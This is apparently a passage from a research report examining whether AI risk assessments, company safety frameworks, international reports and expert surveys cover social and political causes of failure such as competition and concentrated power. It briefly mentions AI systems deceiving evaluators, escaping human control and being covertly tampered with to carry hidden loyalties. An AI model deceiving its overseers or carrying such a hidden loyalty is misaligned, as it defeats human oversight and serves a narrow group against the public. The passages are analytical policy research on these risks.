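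Incentives can also distort the numbers assessors do have. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding workers for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. The number of reported accidents then falls, even though the workplace is no safer.

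Still, numbers let assessors compare dangers and let other people catch mistakes in ways that prose does not. Sometimes they also restrain commercial pressure. Kroll and colleagues describe how large internet companies give each service an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a service uses up its budget, new features may have to wait. Executives can usually overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and leads to a formal review. Engineers can cite the budget when they argue with people who want to launch. This works only because the executives agreed beforehand to take the budget seriously, and a score for the model leaves out that kind of fact.

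### Where the chain stops

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay criticises "if-then" reasoning, which starts with something a model can do and traces the consequences to a possible harm. The essay favours starting with the harm and working back. It compares if-then reasoning to the rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. Attention to the broken levees led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weakened public services and other decaying infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

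Their AI example is a series of reports that chatbots have damaged people's mental or physical health. A company that begins with the model's outputs will list forbidden content and build a filter for it. But users hold very long conversations, which can weaken the model's safety training. An investigator who began with an injured user would notice the length of the conversations sooner, and might also ask why the user had nobody else to talk to or whether the company profited from long sessions. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly recommend that investigators of larger disasters trace how weak access rules, poor evaluation and incentives to deploy made the outcome possible, and not only blame the model or its operator.

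The advantage of starting with the model is that one technical finding can rule out every social cause of a particular kind of attack through it, which no study of the company could do. Some safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, rest on an "inability argument" that the model is not capable enough to cause large-scale harm. If that is true for a particular kind of attack, neither a greedy executive nor a weak regulator can cause that attack through the model.

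The advantage disappears once the model has the ability. Safety then depends on the safeguards around it, and on the people who maintain them.

### Two safeguards under one management

Suppose a company protects a dangerous model with a filter that blocks harmful requests and a team that looks for suspicious users. Each misses 1 in 100 attempts at misuse. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, both will miss 1 attempt in 10,000.

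Now add a chance *c* that commercial or political pressure has disabled both. An executive might have loosened the filter and cut the team to get a product out on time. If *p* is the ordinary failure rate of each safeguard, then

*P(both fail) = c + (1 − c)p²*

With *c* and *p* both at 1 in 100, this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.010099, or about 1 in 99. The shared cause has made joint failure roughly a hundred times as likely. Other values of *c* give very different results:

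| Chance that pressure disables both | Chance that both fail | Compared with independent safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | the same |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 | 2 times as likely |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 909 | 11 times |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 99 | 101 times |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 | about 1,000 times |

When the shared cause occurs often, better technology hardly helps. If engineers made each safeguard ten times as reliable, the chance of both failing would fall only from about 1 in 99 to about 1 in 100. Adding a third safeguard under the same management would help no more. The company would gain more by giving control of one safeguard to people the executive can't overrule.

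The hundredfold increase comes almost entirely from the invented figure of 1 in 100, so it is not evidence that companies really behave this way. If the true chance were one in a million, an assessor who ignored it would be wrong by about 1%. Assessors could also count commercial pressure twice, because failure rates from everyday use may already include its effects, though rates from laboratory tests probably leave it out.

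Other evidence does suggest that independence is a risky assumption. Dung and Mai note that ten safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together 1 time in 10 billion if they were independent, but 1 time in 10 if they always failed together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Leveson and a colleague tested programs that different people had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Programs written by different AI models have the same problem. In a later experiment, a majority vote among five such programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

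Those shared causes were technical, but Carlucci and colleagues describe how management could also produce one. In their generic company, the same policy-makers influence what agents may do, how closely staff monitor them and how much review their work receives. Under pressure to get more done, staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that never find anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the workload grows. Each decision makes sense on its own, but they all loosen control at the same time. The researchers worked from public documents and have not confirmed that this happens at any real company.

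*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) finds similar drift in past disasters. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers repeatedly saw damage to the seals on its rockets, but each safe flight made the next one easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies could make the same mistake, since each model released without catastrophe seems to confirm that the tests were good enough. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. These cases therefore support including *c* in the formula but don't show how large it should be.

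Engineers already recognize that several failures can share a cause. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of the particle accelerator at CERN, lists common-cause failures and human actions among the reasons why safety can't be reduced to separate limits on a few quantities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues that probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of components, can cover interactions across a whole system. The mathematics could include political pressure, but the data are missing. An engineer can look up how often the power fails, but there is no comparable public record of how often executives overrule their safety teams.

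According to Kroll and colleagues, Leveson argues that such probabilities are unknowable and that analysts should look for hazards without them. Leaving out probabilities also has a drawback. Carlucci and colleagues listed many hazards but deliberately didn't rank them because they had no data on frequency or severity. A list like this can help an assessment cover more social drivers, but it can't show whether the assessors had given those drivers too little weight.

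### Putting the organisation into the formula

Some technical writers do include organisational causes of failure in their methods, although turning these causes into numbers is harder. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes unclear lines of escalation and weak control over changes in its analysis of how AI fails. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) warns that a poor culture can lead a company's leaders to "systematically underestimate risk".

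Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, reviewed engineering standards and research on risk, and found no equation with an explicit term for how people, technology and organisation fit together. The closest was in a textbook by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, which multiplies the probability of each hazardous event by its severity and by people's exposure and vulnerability to it. They propose

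*R = STA × {scenario, likelihood, consequences}*

where *STA* stands for "socio-technical alignment". It can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value means that a good fit reduces it, and a higher value means that a bad fit increases it. The score depends on the technology's transparency, the operators' competence and trust, and the organisation's training and safety culture.

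Flehmig and colleagues use the example of refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. Engineers then add a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. In a conventional analysis, these additions lower the estimated risk because they catch errors. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the risk could instead rise, because if the monitor and the AI disagree, operators who have not been trained for this may not know which is right.

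The paper presents this as a demonstration rather than a formal validation. It assigns no value to *STA* for either design, and it leaves open how to measure the parts of *STA* and how much weight to give each. It also acknowledges that the ordinary equation can already include organisational problems implicitly, in the estimate of likelihood. If it does, multiplying by *STA* may count the same problem, such as bad training, twice.

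If *STA* is an ordinary multiplier, its scale means that the worst organisation can only double the risk, while an excellent one can cut it almost to nothing. In the example of the two safeguards, one bad management decision made joint failure a hundred times as likely. A formula that caps the multiplier at 2 would include this social driver but give it far too little weight.

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) breaks likelihood and impact down into observable criteria, without adding a multiplier, and turns facts about the organisation into risk indicators, partly to counter companies' tendency to underestimate risk. This should make it easier for two assessors to check each other's work. It may also make cheating easier, because a company that knows the criteria can meet them on paper. Kroll and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and warn that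 documents and checklists can create an appearance of safety without reducing any danger.

### Who gets to ask the political questions?

A company is badly placed to assess its own safety culture, but outside assessors often have instructions that keep them from examining it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, the US standards agency, NIST, published a framework in 2023 that treated risk management as a way to direct and control an organisation. Later work by NIST and the US government's AI testing centre has focused on technical matters, such as how developers should evaluate the potential for misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise studies what model developers can do about cyberattacks. An official whose job is to test models may know that competition matters but have no authority to investigate it.

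Troxell and colleagues describe a subtler effect, in which analysts tend to model what an organisation can manage because it commissioned the assessment to make decisions. A company can change its filter, but it can't do much about its rival's plans or the next election. Leaving those out may be sensible if the assessment is only meant to help the company choose a filter, but it becomes a mistake when a government reads the same assessment as an account of the danger to the country.

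There is less direct evidence that funders rule out political questions, and some evidence suggests that they don't. The hydrogen study came from a research centre that industry partners help to finance, yet it criticised standard engineering practice for neglecting organisations. However, its organisational factor covers only training and culture, and leaves out owners, competitors and regulators.

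Kroll and colleagues see a struggle over professional jurisdiction, meaning the authority to decide which problems belong to which experts. They object that journalists and the AI field itself ask an unrepresentative elite of developers what AI will do to society. They compare this to how Henry Ford and the New York planner Robert Moses used their technical authority to control the social effects of what they built. They think relying on these developers strengthens the industry's hold over public institutions. They also think it gives bad answers, because technical expertise can't replace knowledge of how organisations fail. For example, they question the use of a voluntary security audit if executives routinely release products that fail it.

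That question is a good one, but Kroll and colleagues are also making a jurisdictional claim, on behalf of experts in systems safety and sociotechnical research. To justify it, they would need to show that these experts prevent more harm, and they admit that this research is at an early stage. For example, few studies have tested whether the many proposed ways of documenting AI systems make anybody safer. An engineer who makes a narrow assessment may also be following the division of labour that Weidinger and colleagues proposed, rather than trying to claim authority.

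The social part of safety assessment often goes undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that safety assessments should examine how AI interacts with social, economic and political structures, but notes that audits of organisational safety "are not common".

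## Do published AI risk assessments cover social and political causes?

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared scientific review of advanced AI and its risks. The resulting International AI Safety Report has had two editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026 and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the second edition. If even this report left out social causes, that would be strong evidence for the critics' claim that AI risk assessments miss them.

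### From six systemic risks to two

The headings seem to support the critics. The first edition had sections on six systemic risks, meaning harms to society from the wide use of AI: labour markets, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The second edition has only two, on labour markets and human autonomy. After consultation, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They explain that scientific understanding is most limited there, and that they expected other bodies, including a new UN panel, to cover AI's broader effects.

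However, counting headings exaggerates the change. Privacy violations and copyright infringement are harms, so dropping them removes no cause of failure. Market concentration is closer to a cause, and part of that topic remains in the chapter on risk management, where Bengio and colleagues warn that products in healthcare, finance and education rely on a few models, mostly from the United States and China, so one fault could spread through all of them. Their report no longer has a separate section on what a dominant company might do to its customers or its government.

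The chapter on risk management also lists competition, between countries as well as companies, as one of ten challenges. It adds that many of the people AI products harm are outsiders whose losses the company does not pay for. The section on loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, explains in more detail how competition could contribute to a failure. Organisations under pressure may give an AI system wide permissions, or use it in critical infrastructure, because safer options take more time and money. The section analyses this social cause but does not estimate how often organisations give in to the pressure.

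Concentrated power gets less attention. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists it among the report's subjects, but it has no section of its own. In a box on attacks against AI systems, under cybersecurity, Bengio and colleagues describe how a small group could gain covert influence over a model by tampering with it during development. This is the hidden loyalty that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described as a route to a coup. The section on autonomy is mostly about individuals, such as doctors who became worse at spotting tumours after months of help from AI. Bengio and colleagues give a few sentences to the idea that such effects could accumulate until society crosses a dangerous threshold, which they call highly speculative.

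The writers knew about these theories. The writing group included Davidson and Hadshar; Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*; and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative path. Alondra Nelson, who made the charge in *Science* with Seth Lazar, was a senior adviser. Roel Dobbe, who had criticised the first edition's narrow definition of a system, was an informal reviewer.

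Loss of control gets eight pages, even though it is also uncertain and, according to Bengio and colleagues, current systems can't yet cause it. Weak evidence therefore may not explain why these other dangers get so little space. One difference is that researchers can study parts of loss of control in a laboratory, for example by testing whether a model deceives its evaluators, but can't run a comparable experiment on a coup. Assessors still end up giving more space to the dangers they can test, as the critics say.

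### What happens after the safeguards fail?

The second edition has a full section on societal resilience, which is society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Against a biological attack, for instance, companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, health authorities can trace contacts, governments can stockpile vaccines, and countries can strengthen their joint rules.

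The section also considers how one weak institution can undermine another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because damaged roads and railways delayed staff. An assessor who inspected only the airports would have been too optimistic, like the assessor in the earlier calculation who examined five AI harms separately.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is little concrete evidence of how well these measures work against AI. They also point out that everyone shares the benefits of resilience, so each company or agency has a reason to spend too little on it. The proposals include tax credits, public funding and liability rules, which all depend on a government that is willing and able to act. That is a weak assumption if the danger is that a company has captured its regulator or that a leader is using AI to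 stay in power.

### The UN panel's wider view

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has chapters on the economy, on human rights and democracy, and on culture and child safety, as well as on the science of AI. The UN General Assembly created the 40-member panel in August 2025, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel first met in March 2026 and published the report four months later.

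The panel again emphasizes market concentration. In 2025, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models, and the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The panel infers that a few companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and about when to release a model. It says dominant companies could charge high prices and gain control of the regulators meant to supervise them. Countries that depend on taxing wages could also lose revenue if income moves from workers to owners.

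The panel also discusses politics directly, warning in its summary that concentrated AI capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". But unlike the report on coups, neither the summary nor the chapter on democracy sets out the steps by which this would happen. Much of that chapter is a list of brief findings. The report is preliminary and was written in four months, so it could hardly have gone into more detail. The panel plans a comprehensive report for 2027.

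What a report is asked to cover affects how it analyzes manipulation. Bengio and colleagues first compare experiments on how well AI persuades people, including one with 76,977 participants in which AI shifted opinions on policy by about 12 percentage points. They then consider whether AI would have the same effect outside the laboratory, where people hear competing views and reaching an audience often costs more than writing the message. Only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media came from AI. Leaving out these social conditions would have exaggerated the risk.

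The United Nations panel gives more attention to who controls the systems. It cites a study across 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter government control of the media, perhaps because state media had shaped the training data. It argues that regulators should look at how platforms target and amplify messages instead of judging each message separately. A test of one model's persuasiveness would not detect these political causes.

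Wider coverage doesn't guarantee better analysis. On jobs, the panel contrasts a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with effects close to zero in Denmark. It treats the difference as evidence that institutions change the technology's effects. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because only the American figure is limited to young workers in certain jobs. Bengio and colleagues report that national studies in both countries found no effect on overall employment, and that the losses appeared among junior workers. The gap that the panel attributes to countries may therefore partly reflect workers' ages.

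However, the panel agrees with one of the critics' main methodological demands, that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, and "not the model alone". It also complains that companies design most of the safety tests they have to pass, so the public largely depends on "developer goodwill".

### Did different experts produce different coverage?

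The UN panel's greater coverage of politics doesn't seem to come from having more social scientists. By a rough count of the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, 35 of the 40 members come from computing, engineering, natural science or medicine. The other five are Ressa, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online, Andrei Neznamov, who works on AI governance, and Leslie Teo, a former chief economist who now leads the development of AI products.

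Some cases are debatable. Aleksandra Korolova is a professor of both computer science and public affairs, Hoda Heidari works partly in "societal computing", Martha Palmer is a linguist as well as a computer scientist, and Maximilian Nickel leads research at Meta that includes democratic governance. Counting all four would raise the total from five to nine, which is still less than a quarter. No biography describes its subject as a political scientist or a sociologist.

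The International AI Safety Report had a narrower scope than the UN panel's report, even though its senior advisers included well-known social scientists such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political scientist Helen Margetts and the sociologist Nelson. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-chaired the UN panel's report five months later. Two other senior advisers to the first report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel. Membership therefore does little to explain why the two reports cover different things.

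Their mandates explain more. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and its possible topics include human rights and social, economic, ethical and cultural effects. Thirty-five technical experts given that list will write about society, while social scientists advising on a report about frontier capabilities will mostly see drafts about frontier capabilities. This fits the earlier point that hiring people from other disciplines may not change which questions get studied, although two reports can't prove it.

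Background may still affect emphasis. Bengio and Ressa both put their names to the report, but each emphasised the part nearest to their own field when the United Nations (2026) announced it. Bengio spoke of deceptive AI behaviour and said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm. Ressa said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

The two reports' different mandates also make it unfair to score them against each other. Bengio and colleagues left some subjects out partly because they expected the UN panel to cover them. Weidinger and colleagues recommended this division of labour. Whether it works depends on whether the UN panel covers those subjects and whether decision-makers read both reports.

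The division leaves a gap on the first part of that test. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, and the International AI Safety Report has no section on war. Neither report therefore has an obvious place for two of the paths described earlier, in which a country strikes first because AI has made its missiles easy to find, or an automated army obeys an illegal order.

The second part is also in doubt. The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, thus opposed the body that was supposed to assess the effects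 of that concentration. American officials may still read the report, but they are not obliged to.

### How often do assessments mention competition?

Two reports are too few to show a pattern. In 2024, researchers at MIT made a broader check possible with a database called the AI Risk Repository. They searched for documents that sort AI risks into categories and found 43. They extracted all 777 risks from these documents and grouped them into seven domains with 23 narrower headings.

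In that first version, 73% of the documents covered some socioeconomic or environmental harm, but only 12%, or about five documents, mentioned competitive dynamics, such as a race between companies or countries that leads to unsafe systems. The larger figure covers a domain that includes very different harms, so a document could count towards it by mentioning job losses, or the electricity that data centres use, without mentioning competition.

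The 12% figure is probably the best single number supporting the claim that published assessments give too little coverage to social and political causes. But most of these documents are lists of harms, and competition is usually a cause of harm, so the authors may have left it out without denying its importance. To show that they neglected competition, we would need to check whether they discussed it elsewhere, for instance in a passage on why companies release unsafe models. The count also dates from 2024, before either of the reports above.

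Laws and policies don't seem to fill the gap, at least in the US states, since *Regulating AI* found almost no discussion of centralised power in committee reports. MIT researchers have also mapped about 1,000 governance documents by the risks they address, but they used a language model to code them, and American documents dominate the collection.

### What company frameworks cover

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published plan for testing its strongest models and acting on the results. Most frameworks consist of "if-then" commitments. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, then the company will add safeguards or hold the model back. Bengio and colleagues summarised the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood at the end of 2025. Sorting the risks in their summary gives this picture:

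| Risk | Frameworks that list it (out of 12) |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or similar weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 11 |
| Loss of control, autonomous action or automated AI research | 9 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 3 (Google, NVIDIA, G42) |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 (NVIDIA, Cohere) |
| Concentration of power | 0 |

Some of the figures are too high, because Anthropic was still assessing whether to set a threshold for cyberattacks, and Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context instead of setting capability thresholds. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy covered in this summary with the 2026 policy described earlier.

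Manipulation is the listed risk closest to politics, and companies have disagreed about whether to include it. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The company removed it in 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through other policies, such as its rules for users. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework the same year. Even frameworks that include manipulation treat it as something a model can do, which is a separate issue from whether a government is buying that ability or a platform is profiting from it.

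None of the twelve lists concentration of power as a risk, including power concentrated in the company itself. Several require strong security, which would stop outsiders from stealing a model. But the report on AI-enabled coups also covers the threat from people who already have legitimate access, such as an executive with sole control of the company's best system, and security against theft would not stop them.

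Nothing technical prevents an if-then commitment from covering social and political causes. Anthropic's current policy already contains conditions about its rivals rather than its models. A company could also promise that once its AI can do most of its researchers' work, no executive may use that AI without leaving a record for an outside auditor, but the executives would have to agree to this restriction.

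The list of risks in a company's framework is also weak evidence of what the company will do. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks rarely set numerical limits on risk like those used for aircraft and nuclear power, and that outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies kept some better than others. If the same is true of these frameworks, a company could fail to manage a risk on its list, or use some other policy to manage one that isn't there.

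### What European rules add

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice to help companies meet them. Companies that sign it and provide the most advanced models have to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents and make clear who in the organisation is responsible for what.

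The Code requires these providers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has signed, so it must assess manipulation under the Code even though it removed persuasion from its own framework. Companies must also look for other serious risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These categories are broad enough to include concentrated power, but a company has no further duties on such a risk unless it identifies the risk itself, and few companies will want to report their own power as a risk.

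Bengio and colleagues list six of the twelve companies in the table as having signed the Code by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was not on the list. The Code probably does more to address organisational causes than political ones. A rule that assigns responsibility for safety may prevent everyone from assuming that somebody else has checked the filter, but it does nothing about the pressure to rush that comes from a competitor.

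Counting mentions of "systemic risk" can also mislead, because the phrase has more than one meaning. In the EU's AI Act, it covers severe dangers from the most capable models, including help with weapons, while in the International AI Safety Report it means harm to society from wide use of AI. A company's document for European regulators may therefore discuss systemic risk at length but cover only pathogens.

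### How much can a count prove?

Counting which social drivers each document covers shows that technical assessments do not leave them out altogether. The International AI Safety Report analyses competition, and the UN panel, most of whose members are technical experts, discusses regulatory capture. The count also shows that concentrated power is missing from all twelve company frameworks.

It is less reliable for anything in between, partly because of coding errors. When a subject is rare, even a fairly accurate coder can make it look much more common than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 documents discuss competition between AI companies, and that a language model correctly flags 45 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950, or about 48. It would flag 93 documents in total, nearly twice the true number, and more than half of them would be mistakes. Researchers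 therefore need to check a sample by hand before they rely on the total.

A count also treats every document as equally important. If 95 obscure papers ignore competition but the five that ministers read explain it well, coverage is only 5% even though the ministers are well informed. The reverse is also possible. The length of a passage doesn't show how seriously its writer takes the danger, either. An expert may write eight pages on loss of control because there are many experiments to describe, and one paragraph on coups because there are no experiments, yet still think a coup is more likely. Finding out how seriously experts take each risk requires asking them, as the MIT group later did in a Delphi study.

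## Do experts rate political risks lower when asked directly?

Asking experts to rate political and technical risks on the same scale can test part of the claim about weight. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 AI experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and may revise their own. The panel rated competition between AI developers as severe as AI-enabled weapons, and the concentration of power almost as severe.

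### How the MIT study worked

To join the panel, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI safety or governance research, or at least three substantial publications on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues emailed people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public form for volunteers and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the direct emails and nominations, through which 163 of 826 people (about 20%) took part. Panel members came from 37 countries, but mostly from North America and Europe.

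The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, they saw how the others had answered, read anonymous comments, and could change their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The list of 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository, the MIT database described earlier.

MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts to divide 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, so a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were told to use the highest level that applied.

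A risk's severity score is the average level, weighted by those points. For example, an expert who gives 10% to minor harm (level 2), 40% each to substantial and severe harm, and 10% to catastrophe produces a score of

2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.5

An expert who divides the points 20, 30, 30 and 20 also gets 3.5, but thinks catastrophe is twice as likely. Two risks can therefore have the same severity score even if experts think one is much more likely to end in catastrophe.

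Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest severity, followed by two others relevant to the charge that technical assessments miss social and political causes of failure.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
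|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |
| Misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's) | 125 | not in the top five | about 17% | 9% |
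| Governance failure | 155 | not in the top five | about 14% | 5 to 10% |

These results count against the simplest version of the criticism, that people who assess AI risk treat politics as a side issue. Competition ties for the highest severity rating, and power centralisation is 0.02 points lower. Dangerous capabilities have a higher estimated chance of catastrophe than either, but the intervals overlap so much that another sample of experts could easily produce a different order.

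Mitigation cuts the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, but the chance from power centralisation, the other social driver, by only about two-fifths. That leaves power centralisation slightly more likely to cause catastrophe than misalignment, a central concern of technical safety research. One expert thought competition between developers would be fairly easy to reduce. For instance, developers could found a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police one another. Another expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often also best placed to capture its benefits.

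The scenario may explain part of the difference. If companies and governments are already making sensible efforts to reduce AI risks, they have probably solved some of the problem of competition. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of these efforts short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

### Who was on the panel?

The study doesn't show whether engineers rate political risks lower than social scientists do, because neither the paper nor its supplement breaks the ratings down by academic discipline. Saeri and colleagues do report the panel's regions, employers, gender and areas of expertise. They have also released their data, so other researchers may at least be able to compare ratings from people who claimed expertise in technical reliability with ratings from people who claimed it in governance.

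The panel seems to have leaned towards governance, which makes it quite different from the engineers in the critics' complaint. Of its members, 57% claimed expertise in governance failure, a larger share than for any other risk except lack of transparency. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. The paper's long list of co-authors, many of whom served on the panel, includes Ze Shen Chin, who had already written about structural risk.

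Experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralisation. If the other 192 had put its chance of catastrophe at 5%, the average for the whole panel would have been about 9% instead of 18%. Self-selection could inflate the figure for dangerous capabilities too, since 152 experts did not claim expertise there. It distorts the comparison only if it is stronger for political risks, and the published figures don't show whether it is.

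In one question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and could pick up to three that concerned them most. If they had chosen at random, at most 12.5% of experts would have picked each risk on average. Instead, 23.5% picked power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and ahead of dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

This only partly answers the problem of self-selection. About 29% of the panel claimed expertise in power centralisation, so specialists could have cast all the votes for it. But 44% claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and only half as many chose it, so experts evidently did not just vote for their own subjects.

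### What did the experts count as a catastrophe?

Saeri and colleagues warn that their scale may suit some risks better than others. It is easier to picture a million deaths from a biological attack than to say when a slow loss of political influence becomes a catastrophe. The five-year horizon adds to the problem, because gradual disempowerment could be well under way in 2030 without having reached the top of the scale. The ratings may therefore understate how much these experts worry about political risks over the long run.

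Other features of the scale could push the ratings up. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the total would reach the catastrophic threshold of $100 billion, even if society as a whole was doing well. Another commented that AI scams had already passed the threshold, which they wrongly put at $20 billion a year.

"Power centralisation" is also a broad heading, and its full title adds "unfair distribution of benefits". One expert cited the ten largest companies' 38% share of the S&P 500, an index of big American firms. Another expected dominant AI companies to squeeze out start-ups. A third imagined the largest AI companies selling personal data to a government for surveillance. The panel's 18% therefore covers more than AI-enabled coups, and nobody can work out the chance of a coup from it.

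The risk categories also overlap. If a company rushes out a model and somebody uses it for a biological attack, an expert could reasonably count the deaths under competition, dangerous capabilities and weapons. One panellist raised their scores for competition after reading other people's comments, because many severe scenarios began with companies cutting corners on safety. The critics want assessors to trace the path to failure in this way. But because the same harm can count under several categories, a high score for competition doesn't measure how much danger would disappear if competition stopped, and the percentages for different risks can't simply be added.

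It is also unclear how much of each risk comes from AI. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post about the study by one of its leaders, asked how much the probabilities would change if the question covered every source of risk. He suggested that if they would barely change, AI might only have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. This is a serious problem for the political risks in particular, because wealth and power can concentrate without AI.

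The absolute numbers are probably less reliable than the comparison between risks. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues note that their panellists are not trained forecasters and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters do, as happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If the experts exaggerated every risk equally, their ranking would stay the same. Even then, power centralisation's place near the top would show only that experts take it seriously compared with other AI risks, not that they give it the right weight.

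### An older survey of safety researchers

An August 2020 survey, which predates the MIT study, also found that researchers rated social causes about as high as technical ones. It went to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say which kind of scenario was probably responsible.

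Three of the five named scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals. In one, a single hostile system quickly takes over the world. In another, many systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically. In the third, AI pursues goals that are easy to measure instead of those people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The other two scenarios were deliberate misuse and a war that AI made worse.

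The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, so the typical respondent thought war and misuse were each about as likely to be responsible as any one of the other three. Because these probabilities are conditional, they measure how respondents divided the danger among causes, not how large the danger was.

Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two options. Most were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The near-tie therefore came from combining differing answers, and few respondents thought all the scenarios were equally likely.

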